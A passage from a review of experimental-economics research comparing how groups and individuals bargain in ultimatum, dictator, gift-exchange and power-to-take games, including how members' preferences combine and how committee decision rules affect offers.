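In both experiments, groups played only against groups, and individuals only against individuals. A proposing group may have offered less because its members wanted more for themselves or because they expected another group to accept less. The design cannot separate these explanations because it changes both the proposer and the responder from an individual to a group.

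Bornstein and Yaniv suggest a specific form of the second explanation. The instructions left the decision rule open, so the proposers may have assumed that the other group would go along with its majority. A lower offer could then have seemed safe, because it needed to satisfy only two of the three responders. If so, groups should offer more to an individual than to another group.

The arithmetic of majority rule only partly supports this idea. In the previous section's examples, majority rule lowered the best offer by two points with one rejection curve and by eight with another, so it could account for some of the ten-point gap. It could hardly account for offers of 20 percent, because on both curves more than half of individual responders reject such an offer, and a majority committee would reject it even more often. Bornstein and Yaniv also note that individual proposers in the experiment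 of Messick and colleagues did not consider the responders' decision rule, though groups might be better at this.

In *Do Proposers Expect Groups to Play More "Rational" Than Individuals?*, Rößle (2011), a student at the University of Passau, tried to test what proposers expect. Individual proposers divided 100 tokens with either one responder or three responders who discussed the offer in an online chat for four minutes. A token was worth 10 euro cents to a proposer or an individual responder and 30 cents to a group, so an offer of 50 gave everyone the same amount. Fifty-six students each played both versions.

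Proposers offered an average of 38.6 tokens to individuals and 60 to groups, the opposite of what Rößle had predicted. When Rößle asked them to guess the smallest offer the other side would accept, they also named a higher figure for groups (47.1) than for individuals (33.6). Only one of the 28 proposers who faced an individual offered more than half, compared with nine of the 14 who faced a group.

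This result is weak evidence. The money was imaginary, and Rößle thinks some participants may have misunderstood the exchange rates. Someone who thought the tokens themselves should be shared equally among four people would have wanted to give the group 75. Offers had to be multiples of ten, and the most common offer to a group was 70. The instructions also didn't tell proposers that the responders could chat, so proposers may have thought they had to convince each one separately.

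Rößle's decision rule gave proposers no reason to treat groups differently. If the three responders disagreed after their discussion, the computer chose one member at random and used that person's decision. With independent responders, a group was therefore exactly as likely to reject an offer as one person. The higher offers must have come from the proposers' ideas about groups or from confusion.

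Experiments with games other than the ultimatum game have had mixed results. For the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, Kugler and colleagues report one experiment in which groups gave more than individuals and another in which they gave less. They recommend more experiments in which groups play against individuals. The few that existed when they wrote used other games and had conflicting results on whether people treat a group differently from a single opponent.

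### The most competitive member

Robert and Carnevale (1997) compared individual proposers with groups of two and four, and again the groups offered significantly less. According to Kugler and colleagues, the best predictor of a group's offer was the offer of its most competitive member. Robert and Carnevale studied only proposers, so their results cannot show whether groups accept lower offers than individuals do.

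Their finding suggests that a group could make lower offers without understanding the game any better than its members do. If every group in Bornstein and Yaniv's experiments had adopted the proposal of its greediest member, and members' wishes had varied as individuals' proposals did, groups would have asked for 56.0 percent on average in the first experiment and 65.0 percent in the second. That would account for about half of the gap between groups and individuals in the first experiment and more than four-fifths of it in the second. The groups' proposals would also be about as spread out as those of individuals, whereas averaging the members' wishes would bring them closer together.

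This is only an illustration, because Bornstein and Yaniv did not monitor the discussions and could not say what each member had wanted. They hoped to find out in later research whether anyone made the strategic argument for a low offer and whether it persuaded the rest.

In Robert and Carnevale's experiment, people who had made an offer as part of a group still made low offers when they later played alone. This is harder to explain by the influence of a single member, because people who had merely given in to the most competitive member should have gone back to more generous offers. Kugler and colleagues suggest that the discussion changed what members wanted or what they thought a responder would accept. Practice may also have lowered offers. In the 1982 experiment by Güth and colleagues, individual proposers who had not played in a group also offered less when they played again a week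 later. To separate the effects of discussion and practice, an experiment would need to compare people who had played in a group with people who had played alone the same number of times.

### Group membership without a joint decision

People may also behave differently simply because they see the other side as outsiders. Robert and Carnevale told some proposers that the recipient was in their own class and others that the recipient was in a different one. Chaserant (2006), in *Minimal group identity and gender in ultimatum games*, reports that proposers offered a fair share more often to someone from their own class.

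Responders can also favor their own group. Chaserant describes an experiment by Kramer, Shah and Woerner with 110 students from two rival American business schools. All were responders, although they believed another student had made the offer. Everyone accepted an equal split of 25 dollars. When the offer was 7.50 dollars, 75 percent accepted it if it seemed to come from their own school, and 43 percent if it seemed to come from the rival school.

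Chaserant's own experiments used groups whose members had almost nothing in common. Participants looked at pictures by two abstract painters and said which they preferred. The experimenter pretended to sort them by taste but divided them at random. Some then played an ordinary ultimatum game over 20 euros, knowing which group the other player belonged to. Others played only as responders and received a fixed offer of 10 or 6 euros.

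The labels affected both proposers and responders, with opposite effects on men and women. Among the participants who received fixed offers, only one of the two groups reacted to the label. Its members rejected unfair offers more often when the offers came from their own group, the reverse of what happened with the business schools. The effect of a group label is therefore hard to predict, and it may differ between the all-male samples of Bornstein and Yaniv and a mixed group.

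Sharing responsibility for an offer may also matter. In *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation*, El Zein, Seikus and colleagues (2019) asked 150 people to divide ten points, sometimes alone and sometimes as one of three proposers. In the group version, the computer averaged the three offers and each proposer kept the same amount. The participants did not talk to each other, and the other two proposers were simulated. People still offered less as part of a group than alone, across an ultimatum game and a dictator game in which a third person could punish the proposer. Discussion and better understanding can't explain that difference.

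El Zein and colleagues think people may feel safer behaving unfairly when they share the blame, although they say their experiment does not establish the mechanism. Participants who were less generous overall lowered their offers the most. Averaging the offers could produce this pattern even if nobody cared about blame. Someone who wants the group to offer 3 points and expects the other two members to offer 4 each has to offer 1 to bring the average down to 3. Members of a joint-decision group have to agree on a single number, so they do not have this reason to exaggerate, but they may exaggerate for other reasons at the start of a discussion.

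### Later experiments with joint responders

More recent experiments with responders who decide together don't clearly confirm that groups accept less. Rößle found no sign of it. Members of responding groups did vote to reject offers of 30 and 40 tokens more often than individual responders did, but only four offers to groups were that low, compared with 11 to individuals. At 50 and 60 tokens there was no difference.

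In Ghorab's (2024) master's thesis, *Joint decision-making and punishment in the repeated Ultimatum Game*, 40 people played as responders against an algorithm they believed was a human proposer. Each person answered 20 offers alone, then 20 jointly with a partner over online chat, then 20 alone again. Offers were highest when the pairs decided together. Ghorab interprets this as the pairs holding out for more and forcing the algorithm to raise its offers. However, the pairs did not earn significantly more than individuals.

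This seems to contradict Bornstein and Yaniv, but responders had different reasons to reject offers in the two experiments. When the game is played only once, rejecting an offer can't bring a better one. In Ghorab's experiment, rejecting an offer could lead to higher offers later, so even a purely self-interested responder might do it. The joint rounds also always came second, and participants' results worsened gradually over the session, so it is hard to separate the effect of having a partner from the effects of practice or tiredness.

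Vollstädt and Böhm (2019), in *Are groups more competitive, more selfish-rational or more prosocial bargainers?*, used a different bargaining game to separate explanations that earlier experiments had confounded. The two sides take turns making offers, so a side that rejects an offer can make a counter-offer. Competitive, selfish and generous bargainers should behave differently in this game. Groups were on average more selfish and rational than individuals, particularly when they were in a weak position. This supports Bornstein and Yaniv's interpretation, because a responder who can only accept or reject an offer is also in a weak position. The support is indirect, since it comes from a different game.

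Other comparisons have found no difference between groups and individuals. Kugler and colleagues cite one that used a variant of the ultimatum game in which responders can destroy their own money to stop the other side from taking it. In *Are group members less inequality averse than individual decision makers?*, He and Villeval found that teams cared less about inequality than their members' first proposals had suggested, but were no more selfish than people who decided in isolation. Members had exaggerated their dislike of inequality in those proposals because they expected the others to be selfish. The members with middling preferences had the most influence on the team's decision, whereas in Robert and Carnevale's groups the most competitive members did.

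## How members' views become one group decision

When a group offers less than an individual would, its members may have wanted to offer less from the start. They may instead have had the same preferences as people deciding alone but combined them in a way that favoured lower offers, or they may have changed their minds during the discussion. The final offer alone doesn't show which of these happened, so several experimenters have recorded what each member wanted before or during the discussion, mostly in simpler games related to the ultimatum game.

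The dictator game is the simplest game related to the ultimatum game. The recipient can't reject the division, so a difference between groups and individuals can't come from different guesses about what the other side will accept.

### A generous result and a selfish one

Cason and Mui (1997), in *A Laboratory Study of Group Polarisation in the Team Dictator Game*, had people divide five dollars alone and ten dollars in teams of two. Individuals gave away 26.1 percent on average and teams 27.6 percent, or about 8 cents more per person, according to *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered* (Luhan, Kocher and Sutter, 2007). The member who was more generous alone tended to have more influence on the team. Cason and Mui explain this by social comparison, in which people adjust their behaviour to look good to others. If generosity looks good, teams should be more generous than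 their members are alone.

Many economists cited this result as an exception to the usual finding that teams are more selfish, but Luhan and colleagues knew of no attempt to replicate it. They ran their own version in Innsbruck with teams of three. Dictators received 5 euros per person in each of three stages. They decided alone in the first stage, as a team in the second, and alone again in the third. Participants knew there would be three stages, but they learned the rules of each only after finishing the one before. The experimenters ranked the dictators by their first transfer and gave every team one member from the lowest third, one from the middle third and one from the highest. Team members talked only by anonymous chat and had ten minutes to agree on a transfer. In a control treatment, 20 other dictators made all three decisions alone.

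| Average transfer out of 5 euros | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 dictators who formed 30 teams in the second stage | 0.94 (alone) | 0.54 (team) | 0.66 (alone) |
| 20 dictators who always decided alone | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.25 |

In the dictator game, teams gave 43 percent less than their members had given alone. Repetition is unlikely to have caused the drop, judging by a control treatment in which people played alone throughout, although the direct comparison between teams and individuals in the second stage is weaker (*p* = 0.069) because the control treatment was so small. Robert and Carnevale's ultimatum experiment did not settle whether people make lower offers after playing in a group because of the discussion or because of practice. The control treatment helps answer this, at least for the dictator game. People who had been in a team gave 28 cents less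 in the third stage than in the first, compared with 2 cents less for people who had practised alone.

### Why the two experiments differ

Luhan and colleagues consider the order of the decisions, the size of the teams and the way the members met. They dismiss the order because Cason and Mui tried both orders and found generous teams each time. They put more weight on how the members met. Cason and Mui called each team to the front of the room, where everyone could see who was in it, and then sent it into the hallway to talk. The Innsbruck students never learned who their teammates were. In *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, Bohnet and Frey argue that social distance affects generosity even when nobody expects anything in return. Luhan and colleagues cite the paper's finding that dictators give more when participants are not anonymous.

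Two of the Innsbruck researchers, Kocher and Sutter (2007), had already seen a similar difference in the gift-exchange game. There, the first mover can make a gift to the second mover, who then decides how much to give back. Economists use the game as a model of employment, with a wage as the gift and effort as the return. Kocher and Sutter compared teams that talked face to face with teams that voted by computer on proposals. According to Luhan and colleagues, the first movers who voted by computer made more selfish decisions. The teams differed both in how they reached a decision and in whether members could argue for their proposals.

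A later experiment makes the chat a less convincing explanation. Franzen and Pointner (*Giving According to Preferences*, 2014) also used teams of three who communicated by instant messaging, and found no difference between teams and individuals in the dictator game. If anonymity and typing were enough to make a team selfish, these teams should have been more selfish than individuals.

Team size may matter more than Luhan and colleagues allow. They think it an unlikely explanation because earlier researchers found no difference between groups of two and three in the prisoner's dilemma, and because teams that used majority rule in their own experiment did not give significantly different amounts from the others. But a team of two has no middle member. If two people split the difference, they give the average of what they wanted, so the average over many such teams equals the average over individuals.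 Three people can settle on the middle wish, which may be quite far from the average. If the members of a team want to give 0, 0.50 and 2.50 euros, the average is 1 euro and the middle wish is 0.50 euros. The Innsbruck dictators' first transfers were somewhat similar, with an average of 0.94 and a median of 0.50. The teams' average of 0.54 is about what one would expect if each team had followed its middle member and nobody had changed their mind.

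### The most selfish member or the middle one

Luhan and colleagues conclude instead that the most selfish member has the strongest influence. They estimated how a team's transfer depended on what each member had given in the first stage. Each extra euro given by the most selfish member was associated with an extra 1.04 euros from the team. The estimates for the middle and most generous members were 0.13 and −0.09, neither distinguishable from zero.

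This evidence is weaker than it looks. About a third of all dictators gave nothing in the first stage, so the most selfish member had probably given nothing in most teams, and the estimate depends on the few teams whose most selfish member gave something. The three members' first transfers together explain only 8 percent of the variation between teams. The estimates also don't imply that teams gave as little as their most selfish member, since they predict a transfer of 0.49 euros for a team whose members had given 0, 0.50 and 2 euros.

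Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, have much better data on this question. They used groups of five, so the members next to the middle can be told apart from those at the extremes. The 130 group members were all students, and each group played as the second mover in a gift-exchange game against an individual. Each side had 10 tokens, and any token one side gave was worth three to the other. Before talking, every member privately recorded how many tokens the group should give back. The group then talked face to face, with no experimenter in the room and no set decision rule. A random draw later determined whether the group's decision or one member's private choice counted for everyone, so members had a reason to record what they really wanted.

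Across 156 such decisions, the middle member and the members immediately above and below each had a significant influence, but the most selfish and most generous members did not. Ambrus and colleagues therefore rejected the ideas that everyone's view counts equally and that only the middle member's view counts. A person's position in the group predicted their influence better than who they were. Members changed groups during the session, so the same person could be in the middle of one group and at the edge of the next.

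On average, the groups gave back less than individuals, which psychologists call a "selfish shift". Ambrus and colleagues attribute it mainly to how members' wishes are distributed. A few very generous people raise the average but have little influence on the group, and the members on either side of the middle roughly cancel each other out. The group therefore ends up near the median, which is lower than the average, even if no one becomes more selfish.

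They use a bargaining model by Banks and Duggan to explain why members with views near the middle should have more influence. In the model, a randomly chosen member makes a proposal and the group votes, repeating this until a proposal passes. Very impatient members accept almost anything to avoid delay, so any member's wish may become the decision, and the expected result is the average of their wishes. Very patient members hold out, so only proposals near the median pass. With intermediate patience, members close to the middle can get their own wish accepted, while those at the extremes have to moderate theirs. This is roughly the pattern in the experiment.

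Following the middle member can't alone explain why groups offered less than individuals in the ultimatum game. In Bornstein and Yaniv's experiments, most individual proposers kept half the pie and a few kept much more, so the median was closer to an equal split than the average was. If group members had wanted the same as individuals and each group had followed its middle member, groups would have kept 50.9 percent of the pie in the first experiment and 54.6 percent in the second. They actually kept 60.8 and 66.6 percent. Assuming that groups followed their greediest member, like the most competitive member in Robert and Carnevale's groups, gives a closer estimate but still leaves part of the gap unexplained. Members of proposing groups must have wanted something different from individuals, or changed their minds during the discussion.

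### Arguments and changes of mind

Psychologists have long suggested that discussion moves a group towards whichever side has the more persuasive arguments. In the Innsbruck chats, someone in 22 of the 30 teams suggested giving little in order to "keep more for ourselves". Members of 17 teams mentioned fairness, but in 11 of those teams they used it to defend a smaller transfer, for example because the recipients would not have shared either. Only six teams had a member who used fairness to argue for giving more. Four people called a particular amount "rational" without explaining why, and two who cited their economic expertise both proposed giving nothing. The most selfish members didn't write more than the others.

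In an earlier, 2006 version of their paper, Luhan and colleagues print the longest chat, which ran to 58 messages. Two members agreed at once to give nothing. One of them had given half of the money when deciding alone, but now complained of having been "the sucker too often" and appealed to democracy, two against one. The third member had also given half alone and held out for a compromise. All three had to enter the same number to be paid, so the other two could not outvote that member, and the team settled on 1 euro. In the last stage, the member who had changed sides gave nothing. This person's earlier private choice did not predict what they argued for in the chat, although Franzen and Pointner found that members' proposals generally matched what they had given alone.

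Members also kept some of the team's view when they later decided alone. In Innsbruck, nearly all dictators whose team had given less than they had alone gave less in the last stage, while those whose team had given more did not systematically become more generous. Ambrus and colleagues found a more symmetrical change, with members moving towards their previous group's decision, especially if they had started at an extreme. Members had no reason to pretend, because the others learned about private choices only at the end and without names. *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?* (Doerrenberg and Feldhaus, 2023) likewise found that people who had decided in a group in a dictator game later behaved differently from people who had decided alone.

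These changes show that discussion does more than combine members' preferences, but they don't show that selfish arguments are especially persuasive. If such arguments were, the groups in Ambrus and colleagues' experiment should have given back less than their members' private choices could explain, and they didn't. Luhan and colleagues make a similar point about their own data. Small transfers seem to have been the norm among their students, so the results fit both the theory that some arguments are more persuasive and the theory that people try to look good to their teammates.

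Another possible explanation, which El Zein and colleagues suggested for their proposers, is that people feel safer being selfish when they share the blame. In one session of the experiment by Ambrus and colleagues, members chose how much to give back when the decision would affect only their own payment, and again when it would affect the whole group's. They gave back less when choosing for the group, and the difference was about as large as the selfish shift itself. Only 15 people took part, and the result fits another motive equally well: people may be willing to give away their own money but reluctant to give away their teammates'. The Innsbruck students who talked about keeping more "for ourselves" sound more like they had the second motive, but neither experiment separates the two.

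### Groups that can hit back

The power-to-take game is closer to the ultimatum game than dictator and gift-exchange games are. Dictator games have no responder, and the second mover in a gift-exchange game does not face an offer to accept or reject. In *Exploring group decision making in a power-to-take experiment*, Bosman, Hennig-Schmidt and van Winden (2006) had 70 students in Bonn play the power-to-take game, nearly all in groups of three, and filmed the discussions.

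Participants first worked individually on a half-hour task, almost always earning 20 German marks each. One group, the take authority, then chose what percentage of the other group's earnings to take. The other group, the responders, could destroy any part of their own earnings before the transfer. If the take authority chose 60 percent and the responders destroyed nothing, each responder kept 8 marks and each member of the take authority gained 12. If the responders destroyed everything, they kept nothing and the take authority gained nothing, but its members still had the 20 marks they had each earned.

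Groups took 60 percent on average and destroyed 20.8 percent, compared with 58.5 percent and 18.7 percent for individuals in an earlier experiment. The data cover only 12 pairs of groups, but they are precise enough to make a gap like Bornstein and Yaniv's unlikely. Because the take rate applies to only half of the money, a gap of ten points of the whole pie would be 20 points here. The choices members first proposed or supported in the discussion also did not differ significantly from individuals' choices.

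Among take authorities, the average and the median of the members' wishes were almost the same in this game (59.9 and 59.2 percent), so Bosman and colleagues could not tell which one the groups used. The groups' take rates varied much less than the members' wishes, with standard deviations of 13.8 and 23.7. Averaging three independent wishes would reduce the standard deviation from 23.7 to 13.7.

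Responders had less room to compromise. Of 35 responders, 32 wanted to destroy either everything or nothing, and one called anything in between "playing". Those who wanted to destroy did not calm down during the ten minutes, and more self-interested members did not talk them out of it. Responders who had expected a lower take rate were more likely to want to destroy (8 of 15) than those who had expected the actual rate or a higher one (3 of 14). Few people on either side used the word "fair". The responders who did all thought the fair take rate was zero, while most of the take authorities who did thought it was 50 percent.

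Seven of the 12 responding groups had at least one member who wanted to destroy something, but only three groups did so. In two of those, all the members agreed. In the four groups with a clear split of two against one, the members talked about how to decide. Three followed the majority and destroyed nothing, and the fourth destroyed half. Responding groups left to choose their own rule therefore seem to decide more by majority than by requiring every member to accept. This gives some support to Bornstein and Yaniv's guess that a proposing group might have expected the other group to follow its majority.

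The fourth group could not have reached its compromise in an ultimatum game, where the only choices are to accept or to reject. A determined minority in that game must either give in or get its way, and four divided groups are too few to show how often it would get its way. A rejection in the ultimatum game also costs the proposer the entire pie, whereas responders in the power-to-take game could not destroy what the take authority had earned. Individual take authorities wanted 81 percent of the two sides' combined earnings, well above the 60 to 70 percent that ultimatum proposers usually ask for. The "wishes" in this experiment are also less reliable than the private choices that Ambrus and colleagues collected, because they come from the first thing a member said to the others, and members of He and Villeval's teams exaggerated at that point.

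Bosman and colleagues calculated how much the responders' decision rule could have mattered by imagining groups in which exactly one of the three members wanted to destroy everything. Under majority rule, no group would destroy anything, and the take authority could take as much as it liked. If that member always got their way, every group would destroy everything. Yet in the filmed discussions, no member of a take authority mentioned how the other group would reach its decision, and they talked about the three responders as if they were one person.

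## Experiments with one proposer and a committee of responders

In the power-to-take game, the responding groups could decide however they liked, so the take authorities had no decision rule to consider. Other experimenters have told a single proposer in advance how many responders must accept, to test whether offers are higher when all must accept than when only one must.

### A committee of five

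The earliest of these experiments, by Messick and colleagues, used a committee of five. Idson, Chugh and colleagues (2004), in *Overcoming Focusing Failures in Competitive Environments*, mention that one inspiration was a house that three siblings were selling together to a single buyer.

Six business students divided 60 dollars. One of them, the proposer, had to offer each of the other five the same whole number of dollars. An equal split would give everyone 10 dollars. Each responder wrote down the smallest amount they would accept. Under one rule, the offer passed if it met at least one of these minimums. Under the other, it had to meet all five. If the offer failed, nobody got anything.

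Most responders either would take 1 dollar, because it was better than nothing, or wanted the full 10. In *Bounded Awareness*, Bazerman (one of the original experimenters) and Chugh report that when one acceptance was enough, the most profitable offer was 1 dollar each, which left the proposer with 55. When all five had to accept, the most profitable offer was 10 dollars each, because every lower offer failed.

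For example, if half of all responders would accept 1 dollar and the other half would accept no less than 10, an offer of 1 dollar has a 97 percent chance of being acceptable to at least one of five responders, but only a 3 percent chance of being acceptable to all five. An offer of 8 dollars is no more likely to be accepted and costs the proposer 35 dollars more. If the share of responders willing to accept 1 dollar is allowed to vary, a proposer who needs only one acceptance should prefer offering 1 dollar to offering 10 as long as that share is at least 4 percent. A proposer who needs all five should prefer it only if the share is about 71 percent or more.

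Proposers hardly distinguished between the rules. They offered each responder 8.15 dollars on average when one acceptance was enough and 8.47 dollars when all had to accept, although the most profitable offers under the two rules were 9 dollars apart.

Generosity could explain why proposers offered so much when one acceptance was enough. A proposer who thinks an equal split is right will offer 10 dollars whatever the rule, and if four proposers in five did this while the fifth offered 1 dollar, the average would be 8.20. A strong dislike of risk could have a similar effect. Neither motive explains why the average offer was below 10 dollars when all five responders had to accept, because 10 dollars was then the fair, safe and most profitable offer. If nobody offered more than 10 dollars, at least 15 percent of these proposers must have offered less and lost everything, and about half must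 have done so if the low offers were around 7 dollars.

Messick and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, the decision rule had no effect on offers. In the second, they made the rule and its implications more obvious, but offers still differed from those that would have earned the proposers the most. They ran the third to find out why, and concluded that proposers were insensitive to what the rule implied and found it difficult to judge accurately what other people were thinking.

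### Two mistakes about a committee

The insensitivity may come partly from a general difficulty with probabilities. In the 1970s, Tversky and Kahneman found that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If a proposer's guesses about the committee stay too close to the chance that a single responder accepts, the proposer will overestimate the chance that all five accept, and offer too little when all must accept. The same proposer will underestimate the chance that at least one accepts, and offer too much when one is enough. Both errors bring the offers under the two rules closer together.

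Proposers may also misjudge what responders will accept, in either direction, because they assume that others have the same minimum as they do. For example, a proposer who would never take less than 10 dollars may not expect many people to take 1.

In *Focusing Failures in Competitive Environments*, Tor and Bazerman (2003) analysed participants' accounts of how they made their decisions. Participants concentrated on their own goals and often ignored the other players' decisions, the rules of the game and how the two interact. To rule out generosity as an explanation, Tor and Bazerman rewarded participants for identifying the most profitable offer, so those who cared about fairness could name a low offer without depriving anyone of money. Participants still tended to ignore the difference between the rules.

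Tor and Bazerman found the same oversight in problems that have nothing to do with fairness. In one, a bidder wants to buy a company worth anything from 0 to 100 dollars a share to its owner and 50% more to the bidder. Only the owner knows the true value. Most people bid between 50 and 75 dollars, reasoning that the company is worth 50 on average to the owner and 75 to them. But the owner accepts a bid of 60 only if the company is worth less than 60 to him, so the companies sold at that price are worth 30 on average to the owner and 45 to the bidder. Every positive bid loses money on average. Bidders make this mistake because they ignore how the owner will decide, and a proposer facing a committee might make a similar one.

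Idson and colleagues then tried to train people to avoid the mistake, using 146 students from Harvard and MIT. Before the takeover problem, some students saw both versions of the committee game and two versions of a game-show puzzle. The versions in each pair differed only in the rules or in the other player's aims. Comparing them helped these students make better bids for the company, which makes it less likely that people are simply unable to reason about rules. A proposer who sees only one rule has nothing to compare it with and may treat it as unimportant.

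Elbittar and colleagues doubt that the original experiments support so strong a conclusion. They note that Messick and colleagues had few observations, and call the lack of a significant difference "at best, inconclusive". A small experiment can miss a real difference. The data do make it very unlikely that proposers changed their offers by anything close to the 9 dollars that maximizing profit required, but don't establish whether the rule had a modest effect or none.

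### Learning to offer less

The proposers in these committee experiments were new to the game. Grosskopf (2003), in *Reinforcement and Directional Learning in the Ultimatum Game with Responder Competition*, instead had participants play repeatedly with randomly changing partners, so that proposers gained experience. One proposer faced three responders, and an offer failed only if all three rejected it. Grosskopf compared these participants with people playing the ordinary two-person game.

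At first, proposers demanded about the same for themselves in both games, as Messick and colleagues would have expected. As the experiment went on and proposers saw the effects of the rule, they came to demand significantly more in the three-responder game than in the two-person game.

Grosskopf compared two accounts of how players learned. In reinforcement learning, players become more likely to repeat choices that have earned them a lot in the past. In directional learning, they consider what would have been better last time and move in that direction. A proposer will want to offer more after a rejection, and may suspect after an acceptance that a lower offer would have passed too. Directional learning fitted the changes from one round to the next, which accumulated reinforcement could not explain.

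Directional learning doesn't require the proposer to calculate anything. If a proposer offers one point less after every acceptance and one point more after every rejection, the offers will settle around the amount that is rejected half of the time. On the rejection curve that Elbittar and colleagues estimated, that amount is 27 points with a single responder. It is 21 points when all three responders must vote to reject for the offer to fail, because each of them rejects 21 points with a probability of 79 percent, and all three do so about half of the time. Real proposers are more cautious and settle on higher offers, but the same process would lower their offers too, because a committee that rarely rejects gives them few occasions to raise their offers again.

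### When only one responder gets the money

Economists usually use "responder competition" for a game in which a proposer makes one offer to several people and only one of those who accept it receives the money. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, studied this game with students in Zurich. A proposer offered part of 100 points to one, two or five responders. If several accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to get the offer. The offer failed only if everyone rejected it. Participants kept the same role for 20 rounds but met different people each time. The stake in each round was 1.20 Swiss francs per player, regardless of the number of players.

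| Number of responders | Average accepted offer, all 20 rounds | Average accepted offer, last round | Where most offers lay in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7 | 41.1 | 40 to 50 (69% of offers) |
| 2 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 15 to 25 (67%) |
| 5 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 5 to 15 (80%) |

Adding a single competitor cut the accepted offer by more than half by the last round. Proposers ended up making offers close to the most profitable ones. With one responder, the most profitable offer was 50, though slightly lower offers earned almost as much. With five responders, the most profitable offer was 5, which was also the most common.

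Fischbacher and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the fall. The first, which they call the statistical effect, is that all the responders are less likely to reject when there are more of them. This holds for any committee in which one acceptance is enough, whether or not its members share the money.

The second, the belief effect, depends on who gets the money. For example, a responder might dislike being worse off than others, and so value an outcome as their own earnings minus twice the average amount by which the other players are ahead. Suppose the proposer offers 10 points and there is one other responder.

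- If the other responder rejects, accepting gives this person 10 points but leaves the proposer 80 points ahead. The average gap across the two other players is 40, so the outcome is worth 10 − 80 = −70. Rejecting leaves everyone with nothing and is worth 0, so this person rejects.
- If the other responder accepts, rejecting leaves this person with nothing, the proposer with 90 and the other responder with 10. The average gap is 50 and the outcome is worth −100. Accepting gives an even chance of −70 or −100, which averages −85, so this person accepts.

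Rejecting an offer is worth the cost to such a responder only if it stops the proposer from profiting. If another responder is likely to accept, rejecting won't stop the proposer, so the responder may as well try to get the money. With more competitors, at least one is more likely to accept, so fewer responders reject.

The responders in Zurich behaved this way. Single responders rejected every offer below 10 points, while those with competitors rejected between 50 and 78 percent of such offers. Fischbacher and colleagues also asked responders what they expected their competitors to do, and these expectations explained most of the change in behaviour. The lower rejection rates with competitors also help rule out another account, in which responders care only about money and reject offers by mistake. Mistakes cost less when someone else is likely to win the money anyway, so such responders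 should reject more often as competitors are added.

The belief effect does not arise when the responders share the offer, as they did in the experiments of Messick and colleagues. A committee member who votes against an offer still receives a share if it passes, and so can vote in protest without losing money, whereas a responder who rejects an offer in a competition game gives up a chance of the money. Offers to competing responders can therefore fall much further than the decision rule alone would push them, and the 13.8 points in Zurich should not be read as an estimate of what a proposer would offer a committee that shares. The same may be true of Grosskopf's result, since the paper's title describes the game as responder competition.

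In Halko and Seppälä's *Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2006), 18 students in Helsinki divided 12 euros in several versions of the game, one after another. They offered 3.61 euros on average in the ordinary two-person version and 3.22 when two responders competed for a single share. This drop is far smaller than the one in Zurich, but the Helsinki students made only one offer each to competing responders, and most offered about what they had just offered in the two-person game. The Zurich proposers had 20 rounds to find out how little they could offer.

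In another version, the proposer made an offer to each of the two responders, and both had to accept. The average offer was 2.64 euros each, which left the proposer with 6.72. An equal division would have been 4 euros each, yet Halko and Seppälä describe the proposals as close to equal. The average offer was 66 percent of an equal share, only slightly more generous than the 60 percent in the two-person game.

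Eight of these 18 proposals failed, seven of them because a single responder rejected them. Responders rejected in a quarter of all 36 votes. If each vote had independently had a one-in-four chance of being a rejection, about eight proposals would have failed, nearly seven of them because of a single rejection. The sample is tiny and the offers differed in size, but the votes look much like the independent decisions assumed in the formulas for committees.

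Halko and Seppälä also tried a version in which a responder who accepted always got their own share, while the proposer earned money only if both accepted. They found responders less willing to punish the proposer when accepting guaranteed a payment, but the difference, seven rejections out of 36 instead of nine, is too small to mean much.

### An online experiment with 400 people

Santos and colleagues collected far more data in their online experiment, from 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of the four versions had 100 players. Groups had five or ten members, including the proposer, and an offer had to be accepted by either one responder or all of them.

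Only people who passed a test of the rules could take part. The example offers in the test had similar averages in all four versions, so they are unlikely to have caused differences in offers between versions. Participants received 40 cents, plus up to 60 cents depending on how well they did in the game.

The offers and minimums in the table are percentages of the pie for all the responders together.

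| Group size | Responders who must accept | Average offer | Each responder's share of it | Proposer keeps | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 27.9 | 7.0 | 72.1 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 4 (all) | 32.8 | 8.2 | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 73.5 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 9 (all) | 35.4 | 3.9 | 64.6 | 23.4 |

Proposers offered more when every responder had to accept. The average offer rose by 4.9 points in groups of five and 8.9 points in groups of ten (p < 0.001 for both). A larger increase in the larger group is expected, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who would reject a low offer.

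Minimum acceptable offers rose too, but by less. The increase was statistically significant in groups of five (3.9 points) but not in groups of ten (3.2 points). The two increases are almost the same size, so this difference in significance is not good evidence that group size matters. Minimums were lower when one acceptance was enough. They should have been higher if people rejected low offers mainly for the satisfaction of protesting, because rejecting an offer under that rule costs a responder almost nothing. Perhaps people who can block an offer on their own feel entitled to ask for more, or perhaps people who had just decided to offer more also raised the minimum they entered alongside it.

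Santos and colleagues, who also built an evolutionary model of the game, conclude that stricter rules lead to fairer outcomes. Even under the strictest rule, though, the split is far from equal. In a group of ten, an equal split would require the proposer to offer 90 percent of the pie. When all nine responders must accept, the average offer leaves each responder with about 4 percent and the proposer with 65 percent, or 16 times as much. When one acceptance is enough, the proposer gets 25 times as much as each responder.

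How the offer is expressed probably contributes to this. In the experiments of Messick and colleagues, proposers named an amount for each responder and gave away about 70 percent of the pie. The online participants named a share for the whole group and gave away about 30 percent. A third of the pie may seem like a reasonable offer to a proposer who doesn't divide it among the nine responders. The experiments also differed in their participants and the size of the stakes, among other things, so this is only a guess.

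### How far offers moved and how far they should have

The two experiments' results are closer than they look, although Messick and colleagues found that the rule made no difference to offers and Santos and colleagues found that it did. The 32-cent difference per responder reported by Bazerman and Chugh is 2.7 percentage points of the pie, in the same direction as the 4.9 points that Santos and colleagues found in groups of five. An effect of 4.9 points is hard to detect because individual offers had a standard deviation of about 12 points. An experiment with 20 proposers under each rule would miss it about three times in four. With 100 under each rule, the chance of finding it is about 80 percent.

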